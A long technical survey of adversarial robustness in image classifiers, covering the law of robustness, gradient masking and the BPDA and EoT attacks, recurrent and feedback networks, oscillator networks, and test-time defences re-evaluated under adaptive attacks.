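Several theorems say that robustness needs larger networks. The best known is the law of robustness, from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with *p* adjustable parameters fits *n* training examples, each a point in *d* dimensions. The Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a robust model needs a small one. Leaving out factors that depend on the noise and on how closely the model fits, the law says

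$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A model with about *n* parameters can fit *n* training examples with *d* input dimensions, but its output must change steeply somewhere. Reducing the lower bound on that steepness to a constant takes about *n* × *d* parameters. Having 100 times as many parameters lowers the bound by a factor of 10.

The proof assumes that the labels contain unavoidable noise, that the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, and that its parameter values are not enormous. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all the inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Photographs may have it only approximately, within clusters, and the theorem allows for this. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models for ImageNet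 would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the estimate highly speculative. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

Their theorem measures error in a way that suits predicting a number rather than a class. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) proved a version for classifiers, whose output jumps from one label to another. They replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Under similar assumptions, this distance must be small if a classifier fits its data with only about *n* parameters, and a large distance requires about *n* × *d* parameters, as in the original theorem. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the distance grew as networks got wider.

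Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that roughly *n* × *d* parameters are enough to classify the training images robustly when the classes are well separated. But classifying new images robustly can take a number of parameters exponential in *d*, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. If the images really vary in only *k* directions, the number is exponential in *k* instead. These are worst cases over all data of a given kind, so photos of cats and dogs may be much easier to classify this way.

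These results are not about time, since a wider network has more parameters but a parallel processor can do much of the extra work at once. A recurrent network that runs ten loops instead of one takes about ten times as long but gains no parameters, because every loop uses the same ones. If networks need more parameters to be robust, one pass through a larger network may be a better use of a latency budget than repeated passes through a small one.

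A newer theorem does concern computation at the moment of answering. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compared two kinds of defender. One publishes a fixed model of limited size and cannot change its answers afterward. The other also publishes a model, but does further computation after the attacker has chosen the inputs. They constructed tasks on which the second kind of defender succeeds and every defender of the first kind with the same training budget fails. The size limit matters because without it the first defender could publish the extra computation as part of the model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and the tasks, unlike image classification, are generative, meaning that one input can have many valid answers.

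For classification, however, Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has either a defence of size *S* that withstands all attackers smaller than about √*S*, or an attack of size *S* that fools all defenders smaller than about √*S*. If *S* is a trillion operations, the losing side has fewer than a million, ignoring constants. An earlier result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) required a third possibility, a hidden watermark in the model. The newer theorem does not establish which case applies to photographs, and few real attackers and defenders differ so much in the computation they can use.

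### A slow classifier still has a gradient

A classifier that takes many steps is still a function from images to labels. If the designers of a recurrent network trained it by backpropagating through all its loops, an attacker with the weights can use the same method to work out how to change each colour value to fool it. The extra steps protect the classifier only if they remove adversarial images from within the perturbation budget. If those images are still there but harder to find using gradients, the extra steps have only caused gradient masking.

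Slow designs are especially prone to masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient and a way around each.

Repeating a computation many times can make a classifier seem harder to fool by shrinking the gradient that an attack relies on. Suppose each loop halves the gradient on its way back to the picture. After 150 loops, a gradient of 1 has shrunk to 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to change the picture, so it now changes nothing. The attack fails, but that doesn't show that the classifier is right on nearby images. Repetition can also make gradients explode. When the loop moves a picture towards a set of "clean" pictures, Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through it by searching only among pictures that it would leave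 unchanged.

A defence can also include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying. Red values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a slight increase appears to have no effect and the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Here the attacker can treat rounding as if it changed nothing. If the gradient at the rounded picture points towards more red, two steps of 2 raise the value from 118 to 122, which rounds to 128. The classifier therefore receives a value 16 higher, although the attacker has used only 4 of the permitted 8. When Athalye and colleagues also used the smooth replacement on the forward pass, their attacks became much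 weaker or failed entirely.

The third way is randomness. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to decide whether to mirror each picture before classifying it. For some colour value, an increase raises the loss by 3 units if the picture is mirrored and lowers it by 1 if it isn't. An attack that looks at one toss per step moves the value up about half the time and down the other half, and gets nowhere. The average effect is +1, so the value should go up every time. Expectation over transformation (EoT) finds this average by running the defence several times per step. In symbols, with *t* for the random transformation and *L* for the loss,

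$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big].$$

The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make pictures that stay adversarial when the camera moves.

With these tools, Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. These were not the nine that Croce and colleagues later timed. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The attacks cut six of those seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy, while the seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

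Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- Attacks without access to the model succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- Some images survive even when the attacker has no budget limit and could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
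- A much larger budget does not produce more successful attacks.

The iterative solver fits the second sign closely, because an attack that ignored the solver beat the attack designed for it. The five signs can point to masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warned that some masked defences show none of the signs, after researchers had begun treating that result as proof that a defence was sound.

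### Who pays for the extra steps

A slow classifier does make attacks slower. Suppose each loop of a 10-loop recurrent network takes as much work as a full pass through the ResNet-50, which takes 6.3 milliseconds, and that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, as it typically does. A 100-step attack would then take about 1.9 seconds on the ResNet-50 and 19 seconds on the recurrent network.

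| Classifier | Time to classify one image | Time to attack one image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 6.3 ms | 1.9 s | 300 |
| Ten loops | 63 ms | 19 s | 300 |
| Ten loops with randomness, attack averages 20 runs per step | 63 ms | 6.3 min | 6,000 |

The loops multiply the compute needed by both the attacker and the defender by ten, so the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's doesn't change. Randomness raises that ratio because the defender runs the classifier once, while the attacker has to average over many runs.

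The ratio also understates the defender's burden, because the defender doesn't know which images are adversarial and must spend the extra time on all of them. For a service that labels a million images a day, the nine additional loops add nearly 16 hours of processor time daily. They add 17 seconds to the time an attacker needs to make each adversarial image. The defender's total added time equals the attacker's only if one image in 300 is an attack. An attacker can also make an image once and submit it many times, and has no deadline.

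A slower classifier also takes longer to train. Adversarial training with seven attack steps runs eight forward and backward passes on each batch, and each pass takes ten times as long with ten loops. With a fixed amount of training compute, the slow network therefore trains on a tenth as many batches. This is one reason training may not find the better classifiers that a longer latency budget allows.

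### Defending by making attacks slow

A defence proposed in 2024 is designed partly to make attacks take longer. In the revised version of *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) clean each picture before classifying it, using a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into pictures in many small steps. They run two linked cleaning paths, partly so that an attacker has to work through both, and suggest adding more paths to slow attacks further.

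In a small timing test on one graphics processor, cleaning took 35 seconds with DiffPure, an earlier single-path defence, and 73 seconds with two paths. An attack using BPDA and 20 EoT runs took 42 minutes against DiffPure and just over two hours against the two-path version. The attack therefore took 71 times as long as the cleaning with DiffPure, and 103 times as long with two paths.

The gain in robustness was much less clear. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under that type of attack was 80.9% for DiffPure and 81.3% for two paths, each with a spread of about 3.5 points. A stronger attack, which combines PGD with EoT, cut the scores to 46.9% and 53.1%. Those percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that few images were tested; in a set of 32, the difference would be two images. The two-path defence scored 93.8% against a third attack, DiffAttack, but Yeh and colleagues explain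 that DiffAttack targets only one path. They also acknowledge that their approximate gradients may overstate the defence's robustness. When they used a more detailed backward pass on DiffPure, its robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 64.1% on 64 images.

The added time is a weak deterrent. The PGD attack took a little over six hours per image, which wouldn't stop someone who needs one picture by the next day. But a defender who spends 73 seconds cleaning each image misses the 12-second limit for shop products, and would need thousands of processors to keep up with 460 products a second. Attackers can also take shortcuts, as the PGD attack already does by simulating the cleaning with fewer steps than the defence uses.

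More steps would not help much either. Yeh and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's grows with the logarithm of the number of cleaning steps, multiplied by the number of EoT runs. With 20 runs, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 raises the ratio only from 133 to 153, while doubling the defender's time per image. Long attacks also make the defence hard to test. At six hours per image, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one after another would take about seven years, so the robust accuracy of such a defence is estimated from small samples.

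Cryptography relies on attacks being slow, and a slightly longer key adds almost no work for the user while enormously multiplying the attacker's. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) showed that a classifier can get this kind of protection if its designers may alter the task, for instance by adding a digital signature to genuine inputs. It left open whether the same is true for natural problems such as image classification.

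Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, found another way to shift the computational burden to the attacker. They proved that finding an adversarial image for a standard type of network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Choosing weights that make the network robust, even around a single image, belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe is harder still, because the network must classify *every* nearby image correctly and an attacker needs only one that it misclassifies. These are worst-case results, and in practice PGD fools ordinary networks in seconds.

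The proposed defense, Counter-Attack, reverses which side has the harder problem by checking images at test time. The defender attacks each incoming image and flags it if any image within a distance ε gets a different label. This catches every adversarial image made with a change of at most ε, because the original image is also within that distance and has a different label. An attacker can try to fool the check with a larger change, but in the worst case that problem is in the harder complexity class.

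The guarantee requires an exact search, which Marro and Lombardi could run only on networks with at most about 80,000 parameters. Ordinary attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial image by only 2% to 5% on average, but they give no guarantee. Counter-Attack also flags some harmless images, and it doesn't label the images it flags, so a person or a slower model would have to. Attacks at 8/255 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by more than 41 percentage points, so an equally strong check would flag at least 41 of every 100 clean images.

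## Networks with feedback and repeated looks at the image

The most direct way to copy the brain's feedback is to connect a network's later layers back to its earlier ones and run the network on the same picture several times. The runs must happen in sequence, so each one adds latency. Other designs copy eye movements by classifying several partly blurred views of one picture. Researchers have attacked both kinds of network, and some have measured how accuracy changes with the number of steps.

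### A guess, a correction and a second guess

CNN-F is a convolutional network, which finds features by sliding small filters across a picture, with feedback added. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, based it on the theory that the brain checks what the eyes report against an internal model of the world. It classifies a picture in five steps:

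1. First guess. The early layers turn the picture into a set of features, and the later layers turn those features into a score for each class. The network also records which of its units were active.
2. Generated features. The network runs backwards from the class scores and the record of active units, and produces the features that would fit them.
3. Comparison. The program subtracts the current features from the generated ones.
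4. Corrected features. It moves the current features a small part of the way towards the generated ones.
5. Second guess. The later layers run again on the corrected features and give new class scores.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for a set number of iterations. With $\hat h_t$ for the features at iteration *t*, *g* for the generated features and η for the step size, the correction is

$$\hat h_{t+1} = \hat h_t + \eta\,(g - \hat h_t).$$

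In the CIFAR-10 experiments, η was 0.1. If a feature has the value 2.0 and the feedback generates 1.0, the corrected value is 1.9. If the feedback generates 1.0 again, the next value is 1.81, so two iterations close about a fifth of the gap. The program corrects the output of each later layer in the same way.

The loop aims for what Huang and colleagues call self-consistency. Write $\hat y$ for the label and $\hat z$ for the record of active units. The three quantities are self-consistent when each is the most probable value given the other two:

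$$\hat y = \arg\max_y p(y\mid \hat h,\hat z),\qquad \hat h = \arg\max_h p(h\mid \hat y,\hat z),\qquad \hat z = \arg\max_z p(z\mid \hat h,\hat y).$$

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network's first guess is narrowly "dog". The feedback uses all the class scores, so the generated features still look a good deal like a cat's, and the correction may change the second guess back to "cat". But self-consistency doesn't guarantee the right answer. If the altered picture gives "dog" a very high score, the feedback generates dog features, and the correction can make the error more stable. Training penalises generated features that differ greatly from the picture's own, but the attacker has altered those as well.

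Two iterations take an initial forward pass, then two backward and two forward passes, for a total of five. If each took as long as a pass through the ResNet-50 in the 2019 speed test, the total would be about 32 milliseconds. That just fits between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, but is about twice the 15-millisecond limit for online classification.

### Attacking one pass or all of them

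Huang and colleagues adversarially trained CNN-F and a plain network with the same layout, then attacked both on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. One attack on CNN-F targeted the output of the first pass and ignored the feedback loops, while another backpropagated through all the passes to target the final output. Besides PGD, they used SPSA, which doesn't need access to the network's gradient because it estimates one from the outputs for randomly perturbed images.

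| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, first pass attacked | CNN-F, all passes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| SPSA | 66.6% | 68.8% | 51.5% |

Under the most damaging attack on each network, feedback raised accuracy from 42.3% to 48.9%, and accuracy on clean images stayed near 79%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, feedback raised accuracy by the same measure from 77.1% to 79.6% at an ε of 0.1, with one iteration and class scores averaged over the passes.

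With PGD on CIFAR-10, attacking through all the passes worked slightly worse than ignoring the feedback loops, although an attacker who uses the whole classifier should do at least as well. Huang and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in their Fashion-MNIST tests and gave two reasons, both of which can cause gradient masking. CNN-F's units switch abruptly depending on the sign of the feedback, so the attack has to approximate their gradients. The gradient must also pass back through a computation several times as deep as the plain network.

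The SPSA results make masking look likely. On the plain network, PGD lowered accuracy 24 points more than SPSA did because it had the exact gradient. On the complete CNN-F the difference was only 2 points, so the gradients PGD obtained through the loops were barely more useful than SPSA's estimates. A better gradient would probably have brought accuracy below 48.9%. SPSA also reverses the ranking of the two networks, since the plain network kept 66.6% accuracy and CNN-F only 51.5% when SPSA attacked each complete classifier.

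Other settings of CNN-F show one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed: an attack made without access to the model lowers accuracy more than one made with access. One version generated features for an earlier layer and averaged the scores over all passes. Its accuracy was 67.4% under PGD through all the passes, but 64.9% on images made against the plain network.

Scoring each network by its single most damaging attack also favours CNN-F. Some images that survive an attack on the first pass will fail under an attack on all passes. Under AutoAttack's rule, an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails, so CNN-F would score 48.9% or lower even with these same attacks. The plain network makes only one pass, so there is no second way to attack it through its passes.

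Which pass an attack targets also affects whether the results seem to favor longer processing. Huang and colleagues trained a small CNN-F on clean Fashion-MNIST images and found that it corrected more of its wrong answers to attacked images as it ran more iterations. But they had designed the attacked images to fool the first pass. The later passes were classifying images made against a different computation, much as in a transfer attack, so we would expect some recovery even if every pass were equally easy to fool directly.

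### Training with feedback, classifying without it

Even if CNN-F's gain is real, it may come from the training rather than the time spent looping. CNN-F's adversarial training included goals that ordinary adversarial training lacks, such as making the features generated from an attacked image match those from the clean one. A network may learn better filters from such training and then not need the loops.

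Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two effects. They added three feedback loops between neighbouring groups of layers, along with connections within layers, to VGG16, a 16-layer feedforward network. They trained the resulting network on ImageNet with four iterations per picture, then tested it with and without the loops. Without the loops, it has the same number of parameters as VGG16 and does the same single pass.

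| Test pictures | Ordinary VGG16 | Trained with feedback, one pass | Trained with feedback, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked in one step | 42.5% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Heavy random noise | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Vehicles partly hidden | 34.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

On adversarial images, 4.7 of the 5.4 points gained were present on the first pass, and the extra time at classification added the other 0.7. The pattern is the same for noise and for hidden objects. Much of the training benefit also didn't require many loops. Under heavy noise, networks trained with one loop scored 17.9%, and those trained with four scored 18.2%.

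The split is more informative than the scores because the attack was weak. It took a single step along the sign of the gradient. It could change each pixel value by up to 30% of the colour scale, about ten times the standard CIFAR-10 budget, yet the undefended VGG16 still labelled 42.5% of pictures correctly. Attacks with many steps reduce undefended networks to nearly zero accuracy at much smaller budgets. Feedback in training might have a smaller or larger effect against a stronger attack.

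In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of feedback by adding it to networks whose forward connections were already trained and frozen. Before the feedback first runs, these networks give exactly the same answers as the originals, so any later change must come from the feedback.

Their design follows predictive coding, a theory in which each area of the brain predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the errors to correct itself. They took VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, another ImageNet classifier, and trained feedback connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. Write $e_n$ for the activity of layer *n*, $W^f$ for its forward connections, $d_n$ for the prediction of that activity from the layer above, and $\epsilon_{n-1}$ for the error in predicting the layer below. At each step,

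$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\, W^f e_{n-1}(t+1) + \lambda\, d_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\, e_n(t) - \alpha\, \nabla \epsilon_{n-1}(t).$$

With the default settings (β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01), 80% of a layer's new activity comes from the forward signal, 10% from the prediction and 10% from the layer's previous activity, with a small correction that reduces the prediction error. The picture never changes, so an attacker's perturbation enters again at every step through the forward signal, which has the largest weight.

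The loops helped somewhat. Under random noise, accuracy rose step by step and the networks' reconstructions moved closer to the clean image, even though training used only clean images. Attacks also succeeded less often on average over the steps, but this trend reversed for some perturbation sizes.

Choksi and colleagues reported attack success relative to the first pass. They tested 1,000 pictures that the networks classified correctly at every step, and the attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The results therefore show whether attacks succeeded more or less often after the first pass, but can't be compared with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best defences, and suggest that adding adversarial training might help.

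The method also needs tuning. With the default settings, the loops reduced errors on several kinds of noise, but they improved the overall score on a standard set of 19 image corruptions only after the team adjusted the weights of the four terms. For the ResNet family, the team struggled to find settings that worked for every kind of noise at once.

### Fresh noise and a fixed perturbation

Feedback tends to look more useful against random noise than against an attacker, partly because extra time can bring new information when the noise is random. Hartmann (2018), in *Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks*, simulated video shot in poor light by repeating one CIFAR-10 picture with new random noise and a slight shift in every frame. Recurrent networks improved over the frames, and took longer to reach their best accuracy when the noise was heavier. A feedforward network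 could also gain from the extra frames. Combining its answers with a simple probability rule raised its accuracy on fairly clear pictures from 82% to 85%.

Each frame in that experiment is a new measurement of the same object, so errors in different frames tend to cancel. A network that loops over one adversarial photograph receives the same pixels, including the attacker's change, on every pass. It can add only what it learned in training about how objects usually look. A deeper or better-trained feedforward network can use that knowledge too, which is consistent with the small gain Yan and colleagues found from looping at test time.

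### Several looks at one picture

People get new information from a still photograph by moving their eyes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of copying this. The "retinal" model samples the picture densely around a chosen point and more thinly further away, like the light-sensitive cells in the eye. The "cortical" model cuts out four squares around the point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide on ImageNet pictures, and resizes them all to 40 by 40, so the larger squares show more of the surroundings in less detail. Both models process the picture from five points (the centre and four positions towards the corners) and average the class scores.

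Running the network five times, once per look, might help even without the uneven sampling, so the team also tested a model that averages five ordinary crops of the picture. The eye-like models did better than both this model and a standard network on nearly every test with small perturbations. For perturbation budgets up to 0.02, or about 5/255, they improved on the better of the two ordinary models by about 0 to 30 percentage points. The gain therefore came from how the models sampled the picture, and not just from looking five times.

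The gain disappeared at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, every model without adversarial training fell to about 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The eye-like models were consistently less robust than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which needs only one look. Most of the attacks used only five steps of PGD, although using 20 hardly changed the gain. The attacks followed the gradient through the sampling, so they targeted the full defence.

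The retinal model did have one advantage over adversarial training, since it didn't lower accuracy on clean images. It scored 62.9% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 59.5% for the standard network and 61.3% for the five ordinary crops. The cortical model scored 56.3%.

Unlike a person's, these looks don't have to happen one after another. Reddy and colleagues fixed the five points in advance, so a processor can handle all the views in one batch. A model that chose each point after processing the previous view would have to handle them one at a time.

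Blurred surroundings may also help through training. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduced R-Blur, which blurs a picture and reduces its colour more with distance from the point of focus. The hypothesis is that seeing things at several levels of sharpness teaches people to ignore the fine textures that attacks exploit. If that is right, a network trained on blurred pictures could learn to ignore them too, and might keep some of the protection when it looks only once.

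### Networks of oscillators

The highest reported scores among these designs come from networks that don't generate pictures or move a point of focus. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary units with oscillators, modelled on the way fireflies fall into step with their neighbours. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 that turns a little at every step. With $x_i$ for the arrow, the update is

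$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big[x_i + \gamma\Big(\Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i + \textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The term $c_i$ comes from the image, $J_{ij}$ sets how strongly arrow *j* pulls on arrow *i*, and $\Omega_i$ gives each arrow its own rotation. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow, γ is the step size, and Π resets the length to 1. The class depends on the arrows' directions relative to each other. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours may pull them back.

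Miyato and colleagues trained the network, AKOrN, without adversarial images. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, then added a first stage of training in which the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. Both teams used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the oscillator networks, they averaged gradients over repeated runs (EoT) because the arrows can start in random directions.

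| Network | Steps per layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ordinary layers, no oscillators | repeated | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| AKOrN, arrows in two dimensions | 3 | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| With predictive training, two dimensions | 3 | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| With predictive training, two dimensions | 5 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| With predictive training, four dimensions | 3 | 92.1% | 0.03% |

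Repetition alone gave no protection. The network in the first row repeats ordinary convolutional layers instead of oscillator updates, and AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Keeping the same three steps but giving the arrows four dimensions instead of two also removed nearly all the robustness. The robustness of the two-dimensional networks therefore depends on the kind of update they repeat. Habibi and colleagues suggest that arrows confined to a circle are too tightly coupled for an attacker to shift one feature without shifting the others, but they don't yet have a theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

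The 76.6% is also too high. When Habibi and colleagues made adversarial images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and showed them to their network, its accuracy fell to 70.6%. This attack, made without access to the oscillators, lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did with full access to them. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say better adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

The network did poorly on transferred attacks by the standards of adversarial training. It lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on images made against an undefended model, while Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network lost only about 1. The comparison is rough because the 2017 test used 7 attack steps and this one used 100.

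Some checks did come out as they should if the gradients are informative. Longer PGD attacks were more successful, lowering accuracy from 79.8% at 10 steps to 76.1% at 100. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker than AutoAttack and left accuracy at 81.8%. A version with a fixed starting state scored 76.8%, so the random start doesn't seem to be what weakened the attack. But passing such checks doesn't rule out masking, as Popovic and colleagues warned, and the transfer result is a more direct sign of it.

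### What more steps did

Extra steps can make an oscillator network much better at some tasks. Miyato and colleagues trained one to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 steps, then let it run for 128. On puzzles with fewer given digits than those in training, the share it solved rose from 17% to 52%. But hard Sudoku puzzles, like the "challenge" images in the monkey experiments, aren't designed to fool a particular network.

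Habibi and colleagues found the opposite on attacked photographs. The network with five steps per layer had a robust accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 76.6% for the network with three. Taken at face value, these figures make the slower network 22.5 points worse.

Most of that loss arose because the longer network was a worse classifier even without an attack, perhaps because it is harder to train. Clean accuracy also fell by 21 points, from 86.8% with three steps to 65.4% with five. Of the images that each network labelled correctly before the attack, the three-step network still labelled 88% correctly under attack, and the five-step network 83%.

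The two networks were also trained separately, and the five-step result seems to come from a single run. Five runs of the main three-step version had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but Habibi and colleagues also list two three-step runs with identical settings that scored 75.9% and 30.1%. The comparison therefore shows that a designer can't count on extra steps to add robustness, but it doesn't show that running a trained network for longer makes it easier to fool. Testing that would require taking one trained network, varying only the number of steps it runs, and designing a new attack for each number.

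## Classifiers that run an optimisation on each image

Some classifiers run a small optimisation on each image before they answer, whereas networks with feedback repeat the same steps on every image. They measure a quantity that tends to be low for ordinary photographs and high for adversarial ones, then lower it step by step, much as an attacker raises the loss. Croce and colleagues divide these designs into two kinds. Input purification alters the image, then classifies the result with an ordinary network. Model adaptation instead alters the network's weights or its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next).

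A classifier that runs an optimisation on each image can adapt its defence to that image, whereas adversarial training has to cover every attack in advance. But the optimisation steps have to run one after another, so each one adds latency.

### Altering the image, or altering the activations

SOAP, a purification method that Shi, Holtz and Mishne proposed in 2020, assumes that a classifier should give similar scores to two slightly altered versions of the same picture, and that an attack upsets this agreement. Write *f* for the classifier's scores, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two alterations, and δ for a correction to the image. The defence solves

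$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_d}\; \big\lVert f(a_1(x+\delta)) - f(a_2(x+\delta)) \big\rVert_2 .$$

It works as follows:

1. Set a limit $\varepsilon_d$ on how far the correction may move any colour value.
2. Take five PGD steps that reduce the disagreement between the two versions.
3. Repeat with other limits, eleven in all, and keep the corrected image with the least disagreement.
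4. Classify that image.

The search takes 110 forward and 110 backward passes, and the final classification takes one more forward pass. A parallel processor could run the eleven searches side by side, but not the five steps within each search.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) adapt the activations instead. They assume that activations from ordinary photographs lie near a simpler surface with fewer dimensions, and that an adversarial perturbation pushes them further from it at each layer. Before the classifier goes into use, the program learns to compress each layer's activations and restore them. Ordinary activations come back almost unchanged, and unusual ones do not. For each new image, the defence adds a correction $u_i$ to the activations $h_i$ of layer *i* and adjusts all the corrections together to reduce the restoration error. With $P_i$ for compressing and restoring, the objective is roughly

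$$\min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}\; \sum_i \big\lVert (h_i+u_i) - P_i(h_i+u_i) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

In the version that Croce and colleagues rebuilt, this took five forward and four backward passes.

### Nine defences, attacked again

Croce and colleagues attacked these two defences and seven others on CIFAR-10. The last column of this table gives the robust accuracy of the same network without the extra processing.

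| What the defence does for each image | Slowdown | First reported | Re-measured | Fast model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters the image in one step so that a second network rates it as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters the image in ten steps so that a second network rates it as clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
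| Alters the image to lower confidence in all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects activations, as above (budget 2/255) | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model and averages ten results | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the image so that its own views match each other and not other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes two views agree, as above | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

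The perturbation budget was 8/255 except where marked. Croce and colleagues could not fully reproduce the 50% accuracy reported for activation correction. Their copy scored 34.5% on adversarial images made against the undefended network, before they designed an attack on the defence itself.

More time did not bring more robustness. The slowest defence raised robustness by 3.7 percentage points, and the second slowest lowered it by one. Five of the nine defences started from an adversarially trained network, and none of those five improved on it. The other four started from networks that attacks could fool on more than 92% of images. The generative model made the largest gain, 33.7 points, but it took 176 times as long and was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' single-pass network from 2017.

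Four of the defences weakened a network that was already robust, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The ten-step image alteration lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The differential equation also weakened a larger network, from 66.6% to 64.2%, where its designers had reported 71.3%. Lowering confidence in all classes weakened one network by 2 points but made almost no difference to two others. Matching views lost one point, but it was tested on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which Croce and colleagues say may have hurt the defence.

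A defence can introduce errors because it alters every image, including those the network would have labelled correctly. If an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, a small correction can push it to the wrong side.

On the ResNet-50 that took 6.3 milliseconds per image, these slowdowns would mean latencies from about 13 milliseconds to 3.3 seconds. Only the differential equation method would meet the 15-millisecond limit for online classification. These estimates are rough because measured slowdowns depend on the code as well as the method. For example, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) reports 95 to 158 milliseconds for a defence that combines shifted copies of an image, but the network accounted for only 7 to 28 milliseconds. Slow Python loops that shifted the copies took much of the rest.

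### How the attacks worked

No single attack was best against all nine defences. Against SOAP, Croce and colleagues used BPDA, which usually treats purification as if it changed nothing when computing the backward pass, and so uses only the gradient at the final, corrected image. They instead averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole path of corrections towards a wrong label. With 1,000 steps, this cut robust accuracy to 3.7%. The original test had used images made in a single step against the undefended network, then transferred to SOAP. In that test, one-step attacks often did more damage than longer ones, which is a sign of gradient masking.

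The defence can fail even when the corrections are not zero, and an attacker needs only an approximate gradient. Chen and co-authors had argued that nobody could attack the corrections directly, because the attacker would have to drive them to zero and differentiate through the whole optimisation. Once the optimisation finishes, the network adds the corrections to its activations, so the attack treated them as fixed numbers and differentiated only the last forward pass. This alone lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

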